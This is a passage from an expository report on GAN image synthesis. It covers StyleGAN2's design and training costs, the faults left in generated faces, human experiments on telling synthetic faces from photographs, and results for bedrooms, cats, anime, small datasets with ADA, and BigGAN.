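| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
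| R1 penalty applied every 16th step, to save time | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length regularization | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| No growing, new generator and discriminator designs | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |

Replacing progressive growing and redesigning the networks accounts for 1.03 points of the 1.56-point drop in FID. In a separate comparison, removing progressive growing from the old generator and discriminator barely changed FID, from 4.34 to 4.32. Pairing the new generator with the old discriminator gave 4.33. FID fell to 3.31 only when the residual discriminator replaced the old one.

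The new generator improved path length, for which lower is better. Removing progressive growing while keeping the old networks raised it from 122.5 to 265. Using the new generator reduced it to 169, and using both new networks reduced it to 125. Progressive growing had therefore helped the old design but was unnecessary with the new one. This supports the earlier finding by Mescheder and colleagues that GANs could train at a million pixels without progressive growing.

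Larger networks also improved StyleGAN, but much less than the full set of changes did. StyleGAN with the larger networks scored 3.98, so the changes in design and training account for the remaining drop to StyleGAN2's 2.84.

The table is less clear about realism. Recall rose from 0.399 to 0.492, so StyleGAN2 covered more of the variety in the photographs, while precision fell slightly. Part of the lower FID therefore came from variety. The researchers preferred this outcome because truncation can trade extra variety for cleaner images but can't restore variety the model never had. Better evidence of improved realism is that the repairs removed the droplets and increased the finest detail.

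Comparing the sample faces in the two papers would exaggerate the difference between the models. The StyleGAN paper's sheet of random faces uses truncation at 0.7, and only in the layers up to 32×32 resolution. The StyleGAN2 paper uses 0.5 in every layer, which keeps the faces closer to the average.

### What StyleGAN2 cost

The final StyleGAN2 face model took nine days to train on eight Nvidia V100 processors. That is 72 processor-days, compared with about 56 for StyleGAN and 32 for Progressive GAN. The run used 0.68 megawatt-hours of electricity.

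Karras and colleagues put the whole project's total at 51 years of computing on a single V100 and 132 MWh of electricity. The final face model accounted for about 0.5% of that electricity. Experiments before the team settled on its main ideas took 59 MWh, and more targeted ones took another 31 MWh. Few groups could have afforded that much experimentation, but anyone could use the result because Nvidia released the code and trained models.

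### The faults that remained

*Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a guide on Which Face Is Real?, a website launched in February 2019, lists the most obvious faults of the original StyleGAN. Besides droplets, it shows chaotic backgrounds, mismatched earrings, glasses with a different frame on each side, half a mustache, and mouths with three front teeth. Hair could look like smeared paint or have a glow around it. Some portraits included a badly deformed second person at the edge.

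The second faces in generated images may come from how Nvidia made FFHQ. Cropping a group photograph around one person leaves parts of other people in the frame, at many positions and angles. The training set therefore had far fewer examples of any particular kind of neighbor than of a centered face. None of StyleGAN2's main fixes directly addressed backgrounds or neighbors.

*Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (Hu, Li and Lyu, 2020) reports that StyleGAN2 largely fixed its predecessor's lopsided faces and mismatched eye colors but still left faults in the background, hair and eyes. Their method detects generated faces by comparing the reflections in the two eyes. In a portrait, both eyes usually face the same lights, so the bright spots on them should have nearly the same shape.

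A program outlines the spots of light reflected in each eye, places one eye's spots over the other's, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If each spot covers 40 pixels and they overlap in 30, the total area is 50 pixels and the score is 0.6. StyleGAN2 faces scored much lower than FFHQ photographs. StyleGAN's noise may contribute to the mismatch, since it affects reflections and varies independently from pixel to pixel, but Hu and colleagues did not test that. Their method can fail on real photographs if a light is very close or visible to only one eye.

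*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives rough frequencies for visible faults in StyleGAN2 faces. One person inspected 100 faces, and a researcher checked the labels. The figures below for earrings and glasses count only the images that contained them.

| Share of images | Faults in StyleGAN2 faces |
|---|---|
| Over 50% | Earrings that don't match; glasses that differ from left to right |
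| 20–50% | Hair merging with skin; unreal or oversimplified backgrounds; unnatural blur around the face; misshapen earrings; mismatched or misshapen clothing; glasses merging with the face |
| 1–20% | Wrong number or shape of teeth; odd skin patterns; ears merging with hair |

Most of the common faults were outside the face. Teeth, skin and ears went wrong less often, and the inspection found no abnormal pupils. The children's-face researchers reported only occasional odd earrings and other distortions among their 50,000 images. They used truncation and did not count every small fault, so both accounts can be right.

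In *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images, averaged eight StyleGAN2 faces and found that the eyes were always level, the same distance apart and in the same place, a regularity that isn't visible in a single portrait. The generator had learned this from FFHQ, where the cropping program lines up every face. Farid's examples also include mismatched earrings and a strange shape on someone's shoulder. He notes that people mostly look at the eyes and mouth, so they often miss glaring errors in the background.

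## When did people stop being able to tell the faces from photographs?

Most people could no longer tell GAN portraits from photographs from about 2020, with StyleGAN2. A year earlier, viewers who had passed a screening test still spotted most full-size StyleGAN faces, but did no better than chance on thumbnails from the same kind of model. The date is approximate because the tests used different viewers, picture sizes and ways of choosing faces, all of which can change the error rate.

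### HYPE's viewers

Before running their HYPE test, Zhou and colleagues screened the people they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each candidate labeled 100 images as real or fake, half of them generated by a mix of GANs, and had to get at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes right. The team estimated that someone guessing at random had about a one in a thousand chance of passing.

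In the main test, viewers earned two cents for every correct label, or about $12 an hour, so they had a reason to look closely. They also knew that half the images were fake. A separate group of 30 viewers judged each model. They saw images picked at random from 5,000 generated faces and 5,000 training photographs, so the model's failures could appear. Testing one model cost about $60.

A timed version measured how long people needed to look at a face to tell whether it was real. The first image appeared for half a second, followed by distorted patterns that prevented an afterimage. Later exposures got shorter after correct answers and longer after wrong ones, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The goal was to find the exposure at which a viewer was right about 75% of the time. The test took each viewer about an hour and cost about $360 per model.

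| Model | Photographs | Human error rate | Fakes judged real | Photographs judged fake | Viewing time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | CelebA, 64×64 | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | About 100 ms |
| BEGAN | CelebA, 64×64 | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | About 100 ms |
| Progressive GAN | CelebA, 64×64 | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 364 ms |
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA, 64×64 | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 439 ms |
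| StyleGAN, untruncated | FFHQ, 1024×1024 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 241 ms |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ, 1024×1024 | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% | 363 ms |

Viewers could spot faces from WGAN-GP and BEGAN in a tenth of a second, the shortest exposure in the test. They found StyleGAN's thumbnails as convincing as photographs, judging 62.2% of them real, compared with 60.7% of the CelebA pictures. With full-size images, they correctly labeled about four in five when StyleGAN ran without truncation, and nearly three in four when it ran with truncation.

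### Why thumbnails passed more easily

A 1024×1024 portrait has 256 times as many pixels as a 64×64 one. An earring 40 pixels wide in the large picture would be 2.5 pixels wide in the small one, too small to show whether it matches the other earring. Stray hairs, the edges of teeth and the texture of skin are also lost at that size, so a generator trained on images that small never has to draw them, and viewers can't check them.

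People can also mistake small photographs for fakes, and how often they do depends on the fakes shown alongside them. Viewers called only 5.9% of the CelebA photographs fake when the generated faces came from WGAN-GP, but 39.3% when the generated faces came from StyleGAN. Zhou and colleagues attributed the rise to confusion, as viewers ran out of features that separated real faces from generated ones.

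The gap between 50.7% on thumbnails and 27.6% on large portraits doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the photographs differed too. FFHQ's photographs are more varied than CelebA's, which also made them harder for StyleGAN to imitate.

### Six models and FID

To compare FID with the human error rate, Zhou and colleagues ranked their six sets of faces by each measure and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

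$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of sets, and d is the difference between a set's two ranks. If a lower FID always went with a higher error rate, ρ would be −1. The squared differences add up to 36, so ρ is 1 − 216/210, or −0.029, which is almost no correlation.

That figure depends heavily on the truncated StyleGAN thumbnails, which had the highest error rate but also the worst FID, at 131.7. Without them, the squared differences still add up to 36, but n drops to 5 and ρ becomes 1 − 216/120, or −0.8. Leaving out both truncated sets also gives −0.8. Four or five sets are too few to establish a correlation, but there is no sign here that FID and human judgment are unrelated.

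Truncation is one reason for the conflict, but an FID of 131.7 is still surprisingly high. StyleGAN's truncated FFHQ faces scored only 13.8, and the thumbnails came close to the best on KID, a similar score. The six sets also combine two datasets whose FIDs aren't comparable. FID is therefore a poor guide to realism when one model uses truncation and another doesn't, but we can't tell from this test how well it works otherwise.

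### StyleGAN2 and matched photographs

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested StyleGAN2 with 400 generated faces and 400 photographs. According to the news site The Decoder, they chose generated faces that varied in age, gender and race, and preferred fairly plain backgrounds.

*Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary of the first experiment, explains how the team chose the photographs. A neural network picked out the FFHQ portraits most similar to each generated face. The researchers then selected one by hand, avoiding complex backgrounds, other people and anything else that might give away the answer.

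They ran three experiments, each with different people:

- **Without detailed training.** After a short tutorial with examples of real and generated faces, 315 people on Mechanical Turk each judged 128 faces, with no time limit. They were right 48.2% of the time, a human error rate of 51.8%. According to Farid, they were equally likely to mistake a photograph for a fake and a fake for a photograph.
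- **With training.** Another 219 people learned about common faults in generated faces and received feedback after each answer. Their accuracy was 59.0%, so they still got 41.0% wrong.
- **Trust.** A third group of 223 people rated faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average, as Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, report.

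The trust ratings suggest that the generated faces weren't unsettling to look at. They don't measure photorealism, because a face can look trustworthy without looking like a photograph.

### Why the two tests aren't one series

The error rate was 27.6% for StyleGAN in HYPE and 51.8% for StyleGAN2 in the later test. The difference can't be credited to the newer model alone, because almost everything else about the tests differed too.

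| | Zhou and colleagues | Nightingale and Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | Had passed a test at spotting fakes | Had seen a few examples |
| Knew that half the faces were fake | Yes | No |
| Generated faces | Random draws | Chosen by the researchers |
| Photographs | Random draws | Matched to the generated faces, without busy backgrounds |

The selection of viewers and images probably made the second test harder. A separate experiment gives some idea of how much such choices matter. From July to November 2020, Lago, Pasquini and colleagues (2021), in *More Real than Real*, showed the same people faces from Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. The 600 volunteers in the analysis were mostly European, and many came through the researchers' contacts. Each saw 15 FFHQ photographs and five faces from each model, all of White adults who looked about 20 to 50. Each face stayed on screen for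 three seconds, and volunteers rated how strongly they agreed that it was synthetic.

The team measured people's ability to separate fakes from photographs with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes that viewers call fake, F is the share of photographs that they call fake, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who calls 84% of fakes and 16% of photographs fake scores about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who calls fakes and photographs fake at the same rate scores 0. Someone who calls 31% of fakes but 50% of photographs fake scores about −0.5, which means they are separating the two groups but tending to swap the labels.

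| Model | d′ against FFHQ photographs |
|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 1.32 |
| StyleGAN | 0.02 |
| StyleGAN2 | −0.68 |

The volunteers recognized Progressive GAN's faces as fake 80% of the time, but StyleGAN2's only 26% of the time. They judged 68% of StyleGAN2's faces real, compared with only 52% of the photographs. Every StyleGAN2 face in the test passed as real with at least 40% of the people who rated it.

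StyleGAN's score of 0.02 means that these volunteers could not tell its faces from photographs, whereas HYPE's screened viewers got most full-size StyleGAN images right. The set-up of a test can therefore change the result about as much as the step from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2 appears to. Comparisons within the 2020 experiment are safer because the viewers and conditions were the same. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) also found a wide gap between generators, with people correctly identifying 94% of Progressive GAN's faces but only 25% of StyleGAN2's.

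About a fifth of the volunteers described their methods, and their answers help explain why image selection matters. Among those who were right at least 70% of the time, 67% mentioned the background and 47% the hair. Among those who were right half the time or less, only 14% mentioned the background, and most concentrated on the face. Nightingale and Farid chose plain backgrounds, which removed one of the best clues.

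Backgrounds also affected results in *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), which used faces from StyleGAN3, Nvidia's 2021 successor to StyleGAN2. Its 20 participants judged more than 7,000 images between them and were fairly good at telling real faces from generated ones. The group was small, but the result suggests that newer generated faces don't fool everyone under all conditions.

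### Faces that looked more real than photographs

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) used "hyperrealism" for cases in which people judge generated faces to be real more often than actual photographs. They reanalyzed Nightingale and Farid's data, separating the faces by ethnicity. A quarter of the faces were White.

| Faces | Generated faces judged real | Photographs judged real | Human error rate |
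|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% | About 59% |
| Non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% | About 50% |

The original average of 48.2% accuracy therefore combined two different results. People could not tell non-White generated faces from photographs, and they did worse than chance with White faces.

The team repeated the test on the White faces with 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be real. The three faces most often judged real were all generated, and 93% of viewers took the top one for a real person.

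People who got more of the generated faces wrong also tended to be more confident in their answers. About half the participants did worse than chance and had little sense of which of their answers were right.

The most likely reason for the difference between ethnic groups is the training data. Miller and colleagues estimated that about 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, so the model had more White faces to learn from. Screening out flawed images can't easily explain the difference, because Nightingale and Farid used the same criteria for every group. But nobody in these experiments trained a generator on an even mix of faces to see whether the difference disappeared.

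#### What viewers misread

To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the White faces. Each rated one quality, such as symmetry, familiarity or smooth skin, without being told that some faces were fake. The raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographs, and less memorable. Viewers in the first experiment had tended to take good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, although both were more typical of the fakes.

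A computer program given only these ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. So even the StyleGAN2 faces that researchers had picked by hand didn't match the photographs perfectly. People could see the differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them.

The team's broader explanation is that GANs favor the most common features in their training data, which makes faces look average and therefore real. The first part has good support, but the link between looking average and looking real is less certain, because viewers' ratings of averageness did not themselves predict which faces passed as real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* also cites recent evidence that closeness to the average doesn't reliably predict how real a synthetic face looks.

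All these results apply to selected faces. Miller and colleagues defended the selection by arguing that people who use fake portraits online also discard the flawed ones. The test is therefore a good guide to the risk from fake profile pictures, but a poor guide to StyleGAN2's typical output, with its mismatched earrings and other visible faults.

### Super-recognizers

Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether 36 "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, could also spot StyleGAN2's faces. The comparison group was 89 motivated volunteers with above-average but not exceptional face recognition. Each person judged 200 images of White faces, half of them generated, after the researchers had removed any with obvious flaws.

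*Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and volunteers 50.7%. The super-recognizers outscored a more typical sample by 15 points, which puts that sample at about 42%, close to what Miller and colleagues had found for White faces.

Super-recognizers, unlike the volunteers, were more likely to call a face fake if it was close to the average face, as measured by neural networks trained to recognize faces. The super-recognizers also had a better idea of when they were right. Combining the answers of eight of them improved accuracy further, while combining the volunteers' answers made no difference.

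Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that super-recognizers had a modest advantage, but some ordinary volunteers outperformed them. An unusual memory for faces is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for spotting fakes.

### Five minutes of training

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short lesson would help people detect generated faces. They used 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 FFHQ photographs, each showing one person with an uncovered face. Three quarters of the faces were White.

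The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces with their faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and skin. They then practiced on new faces and found out after each answer whether they were right. The study's list of materials gives the number of practice faces as 20, but its description of the procedure gives 10. None of these faces appeared in the main test.

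Some participants judged one face at a time, while others saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the fake. The trained and untrained participants were separate groups, 664 people in all.

| Viewers | Fakes spotted when shown alone | d′ when shown alone | Fakes picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 30–31% | About −0.5 | 42% |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
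| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

Training helped both groups by a similar amount, but it only brought ordinary viewers up to chance. A general habit of calling faces real can't affect the paired test, yet untrained viewers still picked the photograph as the fake more often than not, so the generated faces did look more real to them.

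Gray and colleagues suspected that people did worse than in earlier studies because StyleGAN3's faces were more realistic than StyleGAN2's. That may be right, but they did not show StyleGAN2 faces to the same people. Only a quarter of the faces in Nightingale and Farid's test were White, which could explain part of the difference in results. Their trained group also received feedback throughout, not just during practice.

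Such lessons depend on the generator leaving visible faults, so they will probably become less useful as generators improve. The team also tested people straight after the lesson and doesn't know how long the benefit lasts.

### What viewers can do now

An untrained person looking at a well-chosen StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3 portrait is now about as likely to be wrong as right about whether it is a photograph, and more likely to be wrong if the face is White. Looking harder at the face may not help much, because its features can be more regular than a real person's. The background, hair and accessories are better places to look, though whoever chose the picture may have picked one with no visible faults there.

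People can still tell generated faces from real ones at better than chance under some conditions. Sulimani and colleagues showed 54 people gray faces cropped closely to exclude hair and background, and they correctly labeled about 65% of both the generated and the real ones. Two thirds said they had used skin texture or other surface details.

This seems to contradict the other experiments, since cropping had removed the most useful clues. But the generated faces came from a commercial website, Generated Photos, and the real ones from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. The two sources may have differed in lighting or retouching, which would have helped people sort the pictures without noticing anything artificial about the faces. Most of the tests above avoided this problem by comparing StyleGAN2's portraits with photographs from FFHQ, the dataset the model was trained to imitate.

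## How far did the gains extend beyond faces?

GANs improved on many subjects between 2015 and 2020, but few came as close to photographs as aligned portraits did. In the HYPE tests, screened viewers tried to tell generated images from photographs. Their error rate was 27.6% for StyleGAN's truncated full-size portraits, about 20% for BigGAN's Samoyed dogs and about 2% for its baseball players, although the BigGAN images were only 128×128 pixels.

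### Why faces are easy

Each FFHQ portrait has one main face in the center, with the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place. The dataset contains 70,000 of these portraits, and Nvidia removed most of the unsuitable pictures.

Alignment removes a lot of variation that a network would otherwise have to learn. Suppose an object could appear at 10 horizontal positions, 10 vertical positions, 5 sizes and 8 angles. That makes 4,000 arrangements, so a dataset of 70,000 photographs would have only about 17 examples of each. If alignment gives every photograph the same arrangement, the network can use all 70,000 to learn how the object itself varies.

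*Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis*, the BigGAN paper, lists unaligned human faces and crowds among the most difficult subjects to generate, and notes that people are often more sensitive to the details in such pictures. Gwern Branwen, who trained StyleGAN on anime characters, argues in *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN* that Nvidia's portraits were so good partly because FFHQ is so clean and consistent. In his experience, StyleGAN could not handle datasets with several objects per picture, or with one object in varying positions.

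### Bedrooms

Bedrooms provide a long record for a subject other than faces, because many GAN papers used LSUN's 3 million bedroom photographs.

| Paper posted | Model | Generated bedroom, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | DCGAN | 64×64 |
| Early 2017 | WGAN-GP | 128×128 |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | 256×256 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | 256×256 |

The pictures grew to 16 times their original pixel count in two years and then stayed that size. A 1024×1024 portrait has 16 times as many pixels as these larger pictures.

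Karras and colleagues compared WGAN-GP with Progressive GAN on 128×128 images of bedrooms and faces. They used sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares small patches of real and generated images. With Progressive GAN, the distance fell by 71% for bedrooms, from 11.25 to 3.31, and by 68% for faces, from 9.28 to 2.96. By this measure, the new methods helped bedrooms as much as faces, but the patches are too small to show whether a bed has a sensible shape.

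The team also trained Progressive GAN on all 30 LSUN categories at 256×256, with a separate network for each. They knew of no earlier GAN results for most of these categories. They considered the overall quality high, though some categories worked better than others.

### Cars, cats, churches and horses

The StyleGAN2 paper compared the new model with StyleGAN on four other LSUN categories, using 512×384 images for cars and 256×256 images for the rest. The table includes the portraits for comparison, and lower is better for both measures.

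| Subject | FID, StyleGAN | FID, StyleGAN2 | Path length, StyleGAN | Path length, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3.27 | 2.32 | 1,485 | 416 |
| Cats | 8.53 | 6.93 | 924 | 439 |
| Churches | 4.21 | 3.86 | 742 | 342 |
| Horses | 3.83 | 3.43 | 1,405 | 338 |
| FFHQ portraits | 4.40 | 2.84 | 212 | 145 |

With StyleGAN2, FID fell by 29% for cars, 19% for cats, 10% for horses and 8% for churches, compared with 35% for portraits. Path length fell by more than half in all four LSUN categories, but by only 32% for portraits. In the earlier pairs of cat and car models with equal FIDs, the model with the lower path length produced recognizable shapes more often. The animals and vehicles therefore probably improved more than their FIDs suggest, although the team did not test them on viewers.

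Some of StyleGAN2's design choices suited faces better than cars. Path length regularization slightly improved FID on portraits, from 4.38 to 4.34, but worsened it on cars, from 2.83 to 3.43. The team saw this as a trade-off that affects less structured datasets. In a comparison of generator designs, one with residual connections had a better FID than the chosen design on cars (2.66 versus 3.19) but a worse one on portraits (3.79 versus 3.31).

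StyleGAN's results on cats show that more photographs don't make up for an irregular subject. LSUN has about 1.8 million cat pictures by Branwen's count, 26 times the number of portraits in FFHQ. Training also ran longer on cats, using 88 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with 25 million for portraits. Yet StyleGAN captured less of the variety in the cat photographs, with a recall of 0.28 against 0.40 for portraits. In a passage Branwen quotes, the StyleGAN team blamed the variation in the cats' poses, the zoom and the backgrounds.

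### Bodies and lettering

A body is harder to generate than a face because its parts move separately and can hide one another. The generator has to get the number of limbs right, join them in the right places and keep them consistent with one pose. Each small patch of skin or clothing may look fine even when the whole figure is obviously wrong.

BigGAN includes a non-local block to help with large-scale structure by letting distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Brock and colleagues still found such structure difficult to generate, especially at high resolution. Partly trained models also showed what they called class leakage, in which a picture of one class has features of another.

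Lettering has to be more exact than most other details. A slightly misplaced whisker still looks like a whisker, but a letter with a misplaced stroke may become a different letter or none at all. The networks described here learned from pixels alone, without a list of letters or words. Training on mirror images, as Nvidia did with FFHQ, adds another problem because half the lettering on hats and signs runs backward.

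Branwen reports that Aaron Gokaslan trained StyleGAN on 256×256 pictures of whole anime characters from games, with promising results after extra data cleaning and a week or two on four GPUs. The model also reproduced the copyright notices in the artwork. Notices that recur in the same form are presumably much easier to learn than signs or captions that vary.

### Anime faces outside the laboratories

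Branwen's project shows what one person could do with Nvidia's code. He began around 2015 with DCGAN and 5,000 to 10,000 pictures of a single character, but usually got reddish blobs before training failed. Over the next few years he tried WGAN-GP and many other designs. The better ones produced fuzzy 128×128-pixel faces, often with eyes of different colors.

Progressive GAN could generate sharp anime faces, but it was too slow for him to train on a large collection. After Nvidia released StyleGAN's code in February 2019, he got better results in one to three days than he had in more than three weeks with Progressive GAN.

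Most of the work lay in preparing the pictures:

1. Download illustrations from Danbooru, a large image collection with descriptive tags.
2. Crop the faces with a detector made for anime, since ordinary face detectors don't work on it. About 5% of the crops were not faces at all, and showed things like elbows or armpits.
3. Remove duplicates and black-and-white pictures.
4. Enlarge the small pictures and convert everything to 512×512.

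The finished model trained on 218,794 faces for about 38 days of processor time, using two consumer graphics cards. The faces were already good after 48 hours of processor time, and the rest of the training mainly improved details such as shoulders and backgrounds. The faults in StyleGAN's portraits were likewise mostly outside the face.

On February 14, 2019, Branwen launched This Waifu Does Not Exist, a website that shows one of 100,000 generated faces at random. It had about a million visitors by the end of March. The faces imitated styles from watercolor to 1990s animation, though many still had visible errors.

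A later project suggests how much alignment and cleaning matter. Another hobbyist, Arfa, trained StyleGAN2 on about 50,000 carefully aligned portraits of "furry" characters, which are animals with human features. Branwen judged the results much better than the anime portraits from his own StyleGAN2 model, which was trained on 300,000 less carefully prepared pictures. Arfa also trained for longer on faster hardware, but Branwen attributed most of the difference to the cleaner data.

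### Training on a few thousand images

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) presented StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets. Its "adaptive discriminator augmentation" (ADA) is meant to stop the discriminator from memorizing the training pictures, and it leaves the networks and the loss formula unchanged.

The team first trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ of different sizes. Each run began the same way, but FID eventually stopped improving and started to rise, sooner with fewer photographs. By then, the discriminator was scoring new photographs more and more like generated images. It had learned to recognize the pictures in the training set, so its scores no longer helped the generator make more realistic images.

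#### Augmentations that don't leak

The usual way to prevent memorization is augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures, for example by rotating them or shifting their colors. With a GAN, these alterations can appear in the generated images. If the training photographs are sometimes upside down, the generator learns to produce upside-down faces.

An earlier remedy trained the discriminator to give an image and its altered version the same score. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that this also lets alterations leak into the generated images, because a discriminator that ignores an alteration can't penalize the generator for producing it. When Karras and colleagues tried this method with small shifts in position, the generated faces moved around in the frame.

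ADA instead alters every image, real or generated, just before the discriminator scores it. The generator also trains on the scores of altered images, but it still does best by producing normal pictures, provided the alterations leave some trace of what the originals were like.

Rotation shows how this works. Suppose the program rotates an image with probability p, choosing 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random. The share of upright photographs that stay upright is:

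$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{4}$$

At p = 0.8, this is 0.2 + 0.2, or 40%, and each of the other directions gets 20%. If the generator produced upside-down faces, 40% of its images would be upside down after rotation, and the discriminator could detect the difference. At p = 1, every direction gets 25%, so the discriminator can't detect which way up the faces should be. In practice, leaks were unlikely as long as p stayed below 0.8.

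The team tried 18 kinds of alteration and kept the 12 that changed geometry or color. The program applies each one independently with probability p. If p is 0.2, only about 7% of images (0.8¹²) remain unaltered, so the discriminator rarely receives the same version of a photograph twice.

#### Adjusting the strength

The best value of p depends on the dataset. Strong alterations worked best with 2,000 photographs, but every kind did harm with 140,000 (FFHQ plus its mirror images). ADA therefore adjusts p during training, using a measure of memorization:

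$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

D_train is the discriminator's raw score for a training photograph, which is positive when the discriminator rates the photograph as more likely real than generated. Each positive score counts as 1 and each negative score as −1, and r_t is their average. If 80% of the scores are positive, r_t is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the target. The program starts with p at 0 and adjusts it every four batches, raising it slightly when r_t is above 0.6 and lowering it when r_t is below.

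#### Results on small datasets

The team tested ADA on five small datasets, training from scratch each time. They preferred KID to FID for these datasets because FID becomes unreliable when there are few real images. Like FID, KID compares features from the Inception classifier, and lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Images | KID × 1,000, StyleGAN2 | KID × 1,000, with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces (faces in museum artworks) | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
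| BreCaHAD (breast cancer tissue) | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| AFHQ cats | 5,153 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| AFHQ dogs | 4,739 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| AFHQ wild animals | 4,738 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

ADA helped most where ordinary StyleGAN2 had done worst. Starting from a model already trained on FFHQ improved MetFaces further, to 0.81. The researchers thought virtually all the images from these datasets looked convincing with slight truncation, but this was their own judgment, not the result of a test on viewers.

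ADA still needed thousands of photographs. With 2,000 from FFHQ, the augmentation probability p rose past the safe level and FID began to worsen. Results were reasonable with 5,000, whereas methods without augmentation generally gave poor quality and variety below 30,000. The team advised collecting as many good photographs as possible before relying on ADA.

The AFHQ cats are close-ups of faces. StyleGAN2 with ADA reached an FID of 3.55 on these 5,153 pictures, compared with 6.93 for StyleGAN2 on 1.8 million LSUN cats in all kinds of poses. FIDs from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, partly because close-ups vary less, but the smaller variation also makes close-ups easier to generate.

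### BigGAN's thousand classes

BigGAN, which DeepMind posted in September 2018, draws all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one network. Its user chooses a class, and the generator makes an image as follows:

1. Look up the class's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training.
2. Split the latent code into equal parts, one for each block of layers. At 128×128, the code has 120 numbers and each part has 20.
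3. Join each part to the embedding, and use the result to set the scale and offset of the feature maps in that block.

The last step resembles StyleGAN's use of styles. The discriminator also receives the class, so it can reject a convincing image of a dog when the requested class is lemon.

Brock and colleagues started from an earlier model, SA-GAN, and added changes one after another at a resolution of 128×128 pixels. The table includes the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier assigns each image clearly to one class and the images cover many classes.

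| Version, with each change added to those above | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN, with batches of 256 | 18.65 | 52.5 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 12.39 | 76.9 |
| 50% more feature maps in each layer | 9.54 | 93.0 |
| One shared embedding per class | 9.18 | 94.9 |
| Latent code sent to every block | 8.73 | 98.8 |
| Orthogonal regularization | 8.51 | 99.3 |

Larger batches and wider layers account for about 90% of the improvement in FID. The team suggested that a larger batch helps because it covers more of the dataset's variety. Training each model used between 128 and 512 cores of Google's specialized processors.

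Orthogonal regularization mainly makes truncation work better. Without it, only 16% of the models tolerated truncation, and others produced oversaturated images. With it, 60% did. It adds this penalty to the generator's loss:

$$R(W) = \beta\,\lVert W^{T}W \odot (\mathbf{1} - I) \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of W holds the weights of one filter, and the formula adds up the squared overlaps between different filters, counting each pair twice. Two filters with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, so their penalty is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, times a β of 0.0001. Filters at right angles add nothing, so training with the penalty favors filters that detect different things. The team expected this to make the generator respond more smoothly to its latent code.

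With truncation, a deeper version of BigGAN matched the Inception Score of real photographs at 256×256 (about 233), with an FID of 8.1. The team also produced 512×512 images without progressive growing.

#### Collapse and memorization

BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, so the researchers used copies of the networks saved shortly beforehand. Strong penalties on the discriminator could prevent the collapse but made the images worse. The R1 penalty at its usual strength made training stable but cut the Inception Score by 45%.

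The discriminator was also memorizing ImageNet. It correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs, but only 50–55% of photographs it had not trained on, which is about chance. The generator did not appear to be copying, since its images differed visibly from the most similar training photographs.

Training was much more stable on JFT-300M, from which the team used 292 million photographs in 8,500 categories. Doubling the width of the layers improved FID there from 23.48 to 13.75, while similar widening had stopped helping on ImageNet. Real photographs scored 1.94, so a large gap remained. Even so, the result suggests that more data and larger networks could still improve GANs on varied subjects.

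### How often objects passed as photographs

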